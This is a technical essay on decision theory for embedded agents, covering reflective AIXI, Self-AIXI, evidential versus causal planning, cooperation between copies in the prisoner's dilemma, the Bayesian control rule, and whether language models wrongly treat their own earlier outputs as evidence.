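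Reflective AIXI is still dualistic because it receives its actions as inputs. Its environment may contain a copy of it, but it does not treat its own action as evidence about what that copy will do, just as AIXI did not treat petting as evidence about the parasite. The oracle lets the agent consider worlds that contain equally powerful agents, but it does not settle whether the agent should treat its choices as evidence.

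### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans on the assumption that it will act optimally later. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following, and picks the action with the highest expected reward based on both. Self-AIXI was originally a model of learning systems that search ahead for good moves and then train a policy to imitate the search results, so that they can search less.

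Self-AIXI uses percepts to update the weights of the environments in one mixture, and actions to update the weights of the policies in the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore calls it "decoupled", meaning that it models itself, but not as part of the environment.

An agent's action can be evidence about its future behaviour. Suppose a course costs 6 to join and pays 10 if the agent also turns up tomorrow. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be following a policy that joins and turns up or one that does neither. If it forecasts tomorrow without counting today's action as evidence, joining is worth 0.5 · 10 − 6 = −1. If it does count today's action, joining is worth 10 − 6 = 4, because joining shows that it is following the first policy.

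The 2023 paper isn't consistent about which forecast to use. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of its equations omits the update on the latest action, which would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". They think this was probably unintended, and their own definition includes the update. The 2023 paper also assumes that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers, but gives no example where this holds. Wyeth and colleagues provide one using reflective oracles. They prove that if the environments and policies are all computable with the same oracle, Self-AIXI's policy is too.

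The 2023 proof that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI relies on another assumption, which Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has verified for any choice of environments and policies. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and describes a case where the assumption fails. An agent wants to get to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Arriving is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying 0, so jumping in is worthwhile only if the agent is more than about 91% sure that it will swim. An agent that is 90% sure stays on its island and never learns whether it would have swum.

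Kim and Lee claim to have a proof without this assumption, for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. Random actions would eventually put the agent in the water. But the guarantee is only relative to the best the agent can still achieve from its current position, so an agent that drowned while exploring would also satisfy it. Kim and Lee's main contribution is a different agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action.

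### Choosing one action and forecasting the rest

Wyeth's post combines the joint mixture with a reflective oracle. The agent has a single distribution over whole histories of actions and percepts, which mixes every program that can consult the oracle. Wyeth calls this reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. The agent chooses by action-evidential decision theory (AEDT), taking the action with the highest expected total reward given the history and that action. Wyeth calls this agent self-reflective AIXI. Its policy is computable with the oracle. If the environment is too, the mixture includes the process that generates the true history, so the agent learns to predict what follows from its usual behaviour.

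AEDT differs from SAEDT in how it values later steps:

SAEDT: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + maxₐ′ V(hae, a′)]

AEDT: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + Σₐ′ P(a′ | hae) · V(hae, a′)]

An SAEDT agent assumes that it will take the best available action next time, whereas an AEDT agent averages over what it expects to do. In this respect, the AEDT agent is an evidential counterpart of Spencer's causal agent, which also forecasts its later choices.

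Wyeth argues for this because an agent that treats its future actions as uncertain should plan only one step ahead, and because an embedded agent may not control its later actions. Wyeth illustrates the second reason with an example credited to Samuel Alexander, in which a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster and radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose that finishing a room is worth 10, but that half the time the radiation makes the robot cause damage worth −50. An agent that plans all its actions in advance, as AIXI does, values entering the room at 10 because it plans to behave properly once inside, so it would keep going back in. An AEDT agent that has learned what happens to it in such rooms values entering at 0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 50 = −20 and stays out.

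The agent copes less well with some other kinds of interference. If something always swaps two of its actions, it will select the action whose result it wants and get the result of the other. Wyeth had earlier designed a "hardened" AIXI that handles this case by working out which actions it really took. According to the post, the new agent's behaviour is defensible because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that does have control.

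We can also run AEDT on two of the earlier problems. In the doctor problem, SPEDT skipped the doctor because it conditioned on a later action that had no effect. AEDT sums over later actions instead, so an empty action can't change its forecast. With the original probabilities, skipping the doctor is worth

0.5 · (−10) + (0.5 · 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) · 1 = −4.82

which is worse than the doctor's fee of 4. In Wells's problem with the light, an AEDT agent with an accurate model of itself foresees that it would pay for the box after looking, which SAEDT ignored. It therefore makes the same choice as SPEDT, and still ends up $2,000 behind the causal agent.

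Planning one step ahead leads to the problem of the two islands, where an agent that forecasts its own actions may not expect itself to swim once it is in the water. Wyeth proposed a theorem to show that a little self-trust is enough: if the agent is nearly certain that it is in a particular deterministic environment and is following its own policy, it will act almost optimally. According to a later edit to the post, the proof is broken because the agent can undervalue actions that it doesn't usually take, and the theorem is probably false as stated. Likewise, in the two islands problem, an agent can predict its usual behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

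If the agent reads its own source code, it may become almost certain of its next action, which brings back the earlier problem of conditioning on an action with probability zero. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But as in the kitten problem, a choice can depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives those probabilities close to zero.

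### How much the joint distribution matters

Wyeth also finds that, with reflective oracles, the joint distribution and Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures are equal up to a constant factor. A single program can run the pair by alternating between forecasting actions and forecasting percepts, so the pair is one of the hypotheses in the joint mixture. Conversely, the joint mixture defines a policy and an environment, which are among the hypotheses in the pair's two mixtures. Wyeth concludes that the two approaches differ only in inductive bias, and that Self-AIXI can more or less learn that it is embedded, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

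This is a reasonable conclusion about learning over a long history, but a constant factor can determine a single choice. In the kitten problem, the evidential and causal agents' probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 2.5, yet they make opposite choices. An agent that meets only one kitten has no chance to correct its prior by learning.

The conditional oracle in Jessica Taylor's COEDT provides another way to build an evidential agent that models itself. In *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, the agent is given a program for the whole universe, including the agent itself, whereas Wyeth's agent has to learn the program from its history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also combines a joint distribution with a grain of truth. According to Wyeth, that paper developed the idea independently and studies this kind of agent alongside a new type of inductor.

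All these agents have unlimited computing power as well as access to the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to its own intelligence, and Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent should use limited computing power. The oracle is a strong assumption too. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify requiring several agents to use the same one, though they think it sensible for a single agent to use one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

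### When the agent is only part of the tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took embedding further in their 2012 theory of space-time embedded intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter describe its most extreme version, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. AIXI, joint AIXI and Wyeth's agent all have a history already divided into actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring's tape has no such division, so someone would have to specify which bits are the action before an evidential agent could condition on it or a causal agent could intervene on it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

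## Embedded agents that plan against each other

Everitt and colleagues' three theories include no rule for deriving a probability from the fact that two players run the same program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team mostly from Google released in November 2025, derives that probability from the agent's prior. Some of the agent's hypotheses describe worlds in which another player runs the same program as the agent, and the agent applies SAEDT to the whole mixture of hypotheses. In a forum thread about the paper, one author explained that the team began with multi-agent learning and self-modelling, found them hard to formalise, and so took up AIXI and reflective oracles. The author's list of influences includes Demski and Garrabrant, and Kalai and Lehrer's 1990s work on players who learn to predict each other.

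### Environments and universes

The paper contrasts two kinds of Bayesian agent. A *decoupled* agent, such as AIXI, has beliefs about environments, and only percepts change them.

An *embedded* agent has beliefs about universes. Like the hypotheses of joint AIXI, a universe generates the entire history, including the agent's own actions, so both actions and percepts change the universe's weight w.

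Averaging the universes by their weights gives a mixture ρ. The mixture predicts the agent's next action, which the paper calls the self-model, and it predicts the percept that would follow each action. An *embedded best response* is a policy that always takes the action with the highest value

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) r(e) + γ maxₐ′ Q(hae, a′)]

where r(e) is the reward in the percept. This is SAEDT with an infinite lifetime. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1 if every reward is.

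The forecast ρ(e | h, a) is defined only if ρ gives the action a positive probability. The paper requires this after every history and calls it a "grain of uncertainty". The condition applies only to the mixture ρ, unlike Everitt and colleagues' action-positivity. One universe where actions are random is therefore enough to satisfy it, and the others may contain perfect predictors or exact copies of the agent.

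Like joint AIXI, the embedded agent behaves differently from a decoupled agent only if its prior connects its policy to the rest of the world.

### Two reasons for conditioning on the action

The paper also considers a causal version, in which the agent plans with ρ(e | h, do(a)) and only percepts change the weights of the universes. This is the method that treats every action as an intervention, which differs from SCDT. The paper gives two reasons for choosing the evidential version.

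One argument for it is that it allows forms of cooperation that a causal agent cannot achieve. This will persuade people who judge a theory by how well its followers do on average, but a causal theorist has already rejected that standard in Newcomb's problem.

Evidential choice also fits existing sequence models, which estimate the probability of what comes next given what came before and don't easily support interventions. That is a good practical reason to study evidential agents, since we know how to learn the forecasts they use. But it doesn't show that an agent should act on those forecasts when they differ from the effects of its actions.

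### A prisoner's dilemma with a possible copy

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other player runs the same deterministic program. Otherwise, the other player runs an unrelated program that cooperates with probability q. The agent's own action is equally likely under both hypotheses, so conditioning on it leaves α unchanged. But if the other player is a copy, both players make the same move. The two actions are therefore worth

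cooperate: 2α + (1 − α) · 2q

defect: α + (1 − α) · (3q + 1 − q) = α + (1 − α)(1 + 2q)

The difference is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so cooperating is the embedded best response when α is above 1/2. The q terms cancel because defecting against an unrelated player gains 1, whatever that player does. With other payoffs, q can change the threshold for α. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1.

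For the causal agent, let c be the probability that the other player cooperates, averaged over both hypotheses. Intervening on its own move doesn't change c. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1, so the causal agent defects at every value of α, even when it is certain that it faces a copy. If q and c are both 0.5, the values are:

| α | Embedded, cooperate | Embedded, defect | Causal, cooperate | Causal, defect |
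|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **2** | 1 | **2** |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | **1.75** | 1 | **2** |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | **2** |
| 0.75 | **1.75** | 1.25 | 1 | **2** |
| 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |

### Learning that the other player is a copy

The paper then repeats the game with γ = 0, so each agent cares only about the current round. This removes the usual reason to cooperate in a repeated game, which is to influence the other player's later moves. The two agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they are copies, but neither knows this at the start.

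If α is at most 1/2, both begin by defecting. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for k rounds against a defector. If the players are copies, one such draw accounts for the whole history, while two unrelated players need two. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that they are copies are therefore

α · mₖ : (1 − α) · mₖ², or α : (1 − α) · mₖ

A copy becomes more likely than not, and cooperation becomes the best response, once α is above mₖ/(1 + mₖ).

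For example, suppose that 10% of the prior is on policies that always defect, and that in each round half of the remaining policies cooperate for the first time. Then mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Cooperate if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Two agents with α = 0.2 defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. Two agents with α = 0.05 never stop defecting.

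The policy is also fairly safe against a player that isn't a copy. An agent with α = 0.2 that meets an unconditional defector cooperates in the fourth round and gets 0 instead of 1. A copy would have made the same move, so the agent now knows that the other player isn't a copy and defects from then on.

Cooperation depends on the players choosing at the same time. If one player moves first and cooperates, the second already knows this, so its own move is no longer evidence about the first player's. Defecting then yields 3 and cooperating yields 2, even between certain copies. A comment in the thread on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the theory as a rigorous, embedded EDT that is "updateful", meaning the agent acts on everything it has learned so far.

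A decoupled agent can behave the same way for a different reason. In the repeated game, the paper's decoupled agent assumes that the other player's current move doesn't depend on its own. If we drop that assumption, it can also consider an environment that copies its moves. With a prior of α on this environment, the odds after k mutual defections are again α : (1 − α) · mₖ, so the decoupled agent starts cooperating in the same round as the embedded one. It falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player's, and nothing it sees will contradict this belief.

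A preference for simplicity seems to support two identical agents about as much as an environment that copies moves, because neither hypothesis requires describing a second, unrelated player. The paper treats a high prior as easier to justify for identical agents because they make for a simple universe, but the copying environment is also very simple.

### Equilibria that depend on untaken actions

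In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other players' actual policies, which stay fixed when the player considers changing its own. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because either player could get 3 by defecting.

The paper replaces this with a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture ρ.
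2. Each agent's mixture gives every history the same probability as the agents' policies and the environment actually give it.

In the approximate version, the probabilities in the second condition may differ by a small amount ε.

The second condition constrains an agent's beliefs about events that happen, but the first also requires a forecast of what would follow actions that are never taken. If both players always cooperate, ρ gives defection probability zero, which leaves the forecast after defection undefined. The paper defines it by taking a limit, much like the trembling-hand approach. Suppose ρ gives mutual cooperation probability 1 − δ and mutual defection probability δ, and let δ shrink to zero. For every positive δ, an agent that defects can be certain that the other player does too. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

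If the players' lapses are independent, an agent that defects expects the other player to cooperate, so defecting is worth 3. Both sequences have the same limit, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, but only the sequence with matching lapses makes cooperation an equilibrium. More generally, if x is the probability that the other player would match a defection, defecting is worth 3 − 2x, and cooperation is stable when x is at least 1/2. The players never learn x, because neither defects.

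In an *embedded equilibrium* (without "subjective"), the agents don't make this choice individually. They all use the same publicly known distribution to evaluate actions that nobody takes. The distribution represents how the agents depend on each other, for instance because they are relatives or because a designer trained them by self-play. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if that distribution holds the other players' policies fixed, and every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but neither converse holds.

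These differ from correlated equilibria, in which the players receive private signals that may be related. A player that ignores its signal still assumes that the others will follow theirs, so correlated equilibria can't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The main theorem is about infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees every move. It assumes that each agent plays an exact embedded best response and that its mixture has both the grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. The agents then play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium from some finite time on, with probability as close to 1 as we like. If they all have the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that decoupled agents approach approximate Nash equilibria under corresponding assumptions.

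The grain of truth assumption requires an agent's prior to contain the true universe. For an embedded agent, unlike a decoupled one, that universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior and on how it plans. Changing the prior can therefore change which universe the prior has to contain.

The result is weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. They still approach a subjective equilibrium, but it is a correlated one because each agent has its own private history. The paper also proves that, in this setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs about the actions that nobody takes, so any restriction on what the agents end up doing has to come from their priors. The paper concludes that agents need to explore.

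### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems assume the grain of truth. To satisfy this assumption for a wide class of universes, the paper extends the reflective-oracle approach to embedded agents and introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor (RUI).

The RUI is a mixture over programs that write out a history one bit at a time. The programs can ask an oracle whether, after a given history, the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is greater than p. The definition is circular because the mixture depends on what the programs do, which depends on the oracle's answers about the mixture. The paper proves that a consistent solution exists if the oracle may answer borderline questions at random, as a reflective oracle does. A given prior may have more than one solution.

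| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The next bit in the mixture of all such programs |
| If a program runs forever | Assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 | Leaves the missing probability out |
| Prior over programs | Can differ between agents | The same for every agent |
| Oracle calls | No limit | A limit for each bit, which the program computes in advance |
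| Planning | Infinite horizon | A finite number of steps, approximately |

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may assign 1 any probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and this choice affects the mixture. The RUI counts only the 0.6 and the 0.1, which is closer to Solomonoff's original method. If the true universe always produces a next output, the arbitrary choice doesn't prevent a mixture based on a reflective oracle from learning to predict it.

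In the thread on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a commenter who was not one of the authors called the differences "pretty technical" and placed the RUI between reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction and logical induction. (Logical induction is a computable method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.)

Exact planning is impossible with a RUI because oracle calls are limited, so the paper's agents plan k steps ahead, with some error, and use the self-model to predict their actions after that. If k grows without limit and the errors shrink to zero, groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each one's policy is nearly a best response. For every fixed k, however, the paper constructs a computable environment and a prior with which the agent never converges to an embedded best response, even though the prior satisfies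 the grain-of-truth condition. The proof also covers Self-AIXI, which looks one step ahead, and disproves a conjecture from the 2023 Self-AIXI paper that the assumption behind its convergence result would fail only in exotic cases.

No computer can run either construction. The RUI limits how often a program consults the oracle, but not how long it computes between calls, so thinking takes no time in these universes. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) sets a stricter standard for embedding, in which the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. By that standard, the agents here are only partly embedded, because they believe they are part of the environment but their computation does not take place within it.

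### How much similarity should an agent expect?

The value of α decided whether the two copies in the repeated game ended up cooperating. The paper tries to ground such numbers in simplicity. It defines the degree of functional similarity between a policy π and an environment ν as

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

S is zero if the prior treats the two players' policies as independent. Suppose there are eight equally likely policies, and the other player is a copy with probability 0.5 and otherwise an independent draw. A particular pair of identical policies has probability 0.5/8 + 0.5/64, which is 4.5 times its probability under independence, so S is about 2.2 bits. For a pair of different policies, S is −1 bit.

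A Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs, provably never treats policy and environment as independent. However large a bound we choose, S exceeds it for some pair of policy and environment. This holds for any universal machine used to measure program length. The idea behind the proof is that a 10,000-bit program and an exact copy of it take little more than 10,000 bits to describe together, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 20,000.

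This is a good argument against assuming independence by default, but it doesn't determine what α should be for the player an agent faces. Simplicity also favours some players that act unlike the agent, since a program that runs the agent's code and then does the opposite is barely longer than a copy. Against such a program, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 3. If the agent gives this hypothesis probability β, it should cooperate only if α is above 1/2 + β. The paper acknowledges that its measure also picks up connections of this kind, and says that it focuses on similarity.

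### When the shared cause is a parasite

The paper appeals to common causes to justify beliefs that connect an agent's policy with its environment. For example, two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two organisms may share genes. But the parasite in the toxoplasmosis problem is also a common cause, and an agent playing an embedded best response treats it the same way, so it leaves the kitten alone.

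Learning may not correct this. Suppose a new kitten arrives every day, the agent has a fresh 50% chance of infection each day, and it finds out every evening whether it was infected. Take γ = 0 again, and let the prior contain two universes. In the "urges" universe, the agent pets with probability 0.8 on days when it is infected and 0.2 on other days. In the "abstainer" universe, it never pets.

Petting would rule out the abstainer universe, so it is always worth −7, as in the original problem. Leaving the kitten alone is worth at least −5, so the agent does that every day. Its record increasingly favours the abstainer universe, and the value of leaving falls towards −5:

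| | P(infected) | Value the agent expects | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 | −7 | −4 |
| Leave | approaches 0.5 | approaches −5 | −5 |

The agent satisfies the assumptions of the convergence theorem, since the abstainer universe is true and the urges universe gives every action a positive probability. Its forecasts of what happens therefore become correct. But it still gets 1 less per day than it would by petting, because its forecast for petting comes entirely from the urges universe, which its history has made very improbable.

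Program substitution would recommend both cooperating with a copy and petting the kitten, but it needs a modeller who knows which parts of the world run the agent's procedure. The embedded agent can learn about such connections from its history, but it treats every correlation with its action alike.

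## Learning agents whose actions are also data

The agents in the last two sections learned from histories that included their own actions, but no computer could run them. Systems that people can build face the same difficulty. A model trained on recordings of experts acts for itself after training, and its actions are then added to a record that had contained only the experts' actions. A system trained by reward may act among people who already know how it tends to behave. In both cases, what the system learns depends on whether its own actions count as evidence.

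### A prize, a frog and an expert

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that the expert opens, and o the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The expert's rule is

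P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

A model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to θ, predicts these games well. It assigns each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert moves, and then correctly predicts a prize.

Now let the model play. It samples a box from its own prediction, so it picks each with probability 1/2. If it then conditions on its choice, as it did with the expert's, it gets

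P(θ = a | a) = (1 · 1/2) / (1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2) = 1

It is certain of the prize whichever box it opened, and half the time it finds the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which deletes the factor P(a | θ):

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(o = +1 | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(o = +1 | θ, a) = 1/2

An evidential theorist can accept all of this argument, even though it seems to favor CDT. The model made its choice by a random draw independent of θ. If it also conditions on that fact, the probability of a prize is 1/2 without any do-operator. Its mistake was to apply statistics about the expert to itself. In the toxoplasmosis problem, however, P(a | s) is supposed to describe the agent that is choosing, so an evidential theorist can't dismiss the correlation in this way.

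### The Bayesian control rule

The remedy comes from earlier work on adaptive control. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) consider a designer who has a good policy for each of several environments m but doesn't know which one the agent will face. The agent should behave as much as possible like the policy for the true environment. Ortega and Braun measure the difference by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode that policy's behaviour using the agent's predictions.

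If past actions count as ordinary data, the solution is a Bayesian mixture whose weights include a factor for the probability of each past action, as SCDT's and joint AIXI's do. If past actions count as interventions, these action factors disappear, which leaves weights of the same form as AIXI's:

P(m) · Πₖ P(oₖ | m, hₖaₖ)

At each step, an agent following the Bayesian control rule draws an environment at random according to these weights and takes the action given by the policy for that environment. Statisticians call this procedure Thompson sampling.

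Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate a new data point. She wouldn't add that point to her data as if she had observed it. But if the data source reacts to the simulated point, she needs to keep the point as an input when she interprets the reaction.

A slot machine with five arms shows how much the action factors matter. In the example of Ortega and colleagues, one arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm but is noisy, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose that the imitator pulls arm 3. The odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other given arm, change by these factors:

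| Result | Pull counts as evidence | Pull counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 6 · 3 = 18 | 3 |
| No payout | 6 · 1/3 = 2 | 1/3 |

An imitator that conditions on its own pulls becomes more confident that arm 3 is best, even when arm 3 gives no reward. If arm 1 is actually best but the imitator is nearly sure of arm 3, its odds for arm 3 over arm 1 typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. If it instead treats its pulls as interventions, those odds shrink by about a third per round.

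Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs stay mostly on a wrong arm, and one of them pulls it 19 times for a total of five payouts or fewer. All three intervening runs try several arms and end up mostly on the best one. (With the stated noise, no arm should ever have a probability above 0.6, so the 18 identical pulls in a row that one run contains would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The runs may come from a less noisy expert.)

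Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that under mild assumptions the control rule converges to the policy made for the true environment. The rule therefore imitates an expert well, but it doesn't necessarily plan well. Suppose the boxes with the prize and the frog had a window, and looking through it was free. The expert never looks, because it already knows which box holds the prize. An agent following the control rule therefore never looks either, and wins half the time when it could win every time.

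### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

The do-operator needs a causal model with θ in it, and a neural network trained on sequences only supplies conditional probabilities. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw θ and show it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Let the agent predict the expert's next action, and sample the agent's own action from that prediction.
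3. Put the agent's action into the history and let the environment respond to it.
4. Ask the expert what it would have done, and penalise the agent by −log of the probability it gave to that action.

The agent chose its actions without seeing θ, so they carry no extra information about θ in the histories it trains on. An agent that learns to predict well on such data learns probabilities of the form P(a | do(past actions), observations), even though it is trained only to condition. In the prize game, the frog is in box 1 in half of the histories where the agent opens that box, so the agent learns to expect a prize half the time.

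A serious drawback of the method is that it requires an expert who knows θ and can answer questions about situations that the agent got itself into. Recordings aren't enough, because once the agent's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the agent's choice may come from a game with a different θ. More data doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

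Imitation learning researchers have since made progress by assuming more about the hidden variable. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a criterion for deciding from a causal diagram whether an agent with limited information can imitate the expert. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) relies on quantities that affect what the expert sees but are unrelated to the hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that, without such an assumption, copying the expert's conditional probabilities and imitating under intervention generally lead to different policies. In a standard example, retold in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a driving system can see the brake light on its dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on while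 a human is braking for a hazard, so the system learns to brake whenever the light is already on.

### Do language models delude themselves?

A language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again, so its own words enter the text in the same form as the user's. Suppose that the user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂. If θ is some fact that the model can't see, ordinary prediction weights it by

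P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Ortega and colleagues would drop the third factor, because the model wrote x₂ without knowing θ. They illustrate the effect of keeping it with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its own false claim about the menu after a customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the user's words reveal a lot about θ, and they report no measurements on language models.

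In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a list. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. With more errors in the history, accuracy at the same turn fell, even for the largest models.

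Earlier errors had little effect on models trained to reason at length before answering. The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest either that reinforcement learning had made these models aim at success instead of a likely continuation, or that removing earlier reasoning from the text let them treat each turn afresh. The first explanation would fit counterfactual teaching, since reinforcement learning also trains a model on histories that contain its own actions, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

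Reasoning tasks give a less comfortable picture. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the text for 11 models on eight tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Telling the model that an attempt had failed did not remove the effect, and neither did having the model detect the failure for itself. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how models rank problems by difficulty with and without their own wrong turns in the text. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13 after two wrong turns, so being reliable on a problem gave little protection. It was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (These figures show whether the same problems stay easy, not how much accuracy falls.)

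*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model it tested, but success still fell by an average of 78.1% for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for most larger ones. The reasoning model R1 recovered much better. All the models named here have newer successors, so the size of the effect in today's best systems is uncertain.

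*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measures how a model reacts to its own words. Armstrong asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured how much the log-odds of the second answer changed. Only one word differed between the two conversations, so that word must have caused the change. Removing a single direction from the models' activations eliminated at least 83% of the change in every model.

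This change isn't necessarily a delusion. In Armstrong's main set-up, the model must answer as a randomly selected adult. If the model is inventing that person, its first answer helps determine who the person is, and later answers should be consistent with it. Similarly, a novelist who has written that a character is left-handed should go on to treat it as true. Ortega and colleagues note that intervening and conditioning agree when the action comes causally before θ. But the menu was fixed before the assistant mentioned it, and the correct sum in Sinha and colleagues' task doesn't depend on the model's earlier performance. In those cases, the model's earlier words shouldn't count as evidence. A model that sees only text has to infer which case it is in.

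### Environments that respond to a policy

So far, the environment has reacted only to what the agent did. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment also reacts to what they are *disposed* to do. In its example, if a self-driving car chooses between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and careful driving may look clearly better. Once people know that this type of car is always careful, they start cutting in front of it.

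A Newcomblike decision process has states, actions and a discount factor, like an ordinary Markov decision process. But its transition rule T(s, a, π) and reward rule R(s, a, s′, π) depend on the policy π, meaning the agent's current probabilities for each action, as well as on the states and the action.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The values are then

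one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5

whole policy: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to one-box, which averages 10. But for every fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing.

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of each action's value, updates it with the rewards that follow, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If the learner one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, so it shifts towards two-boxing. If it one-boxes 10% of the time, one-boxing averages 1 and two-boxing 6, so it keeps mostly two-boxing and earns an average of 5.5 a round.

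Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a learner's policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one if the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up taking the actions it rates highest. Otherwise the learner would eventually rate another action higher and move away from the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring has to satisfy only a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition.

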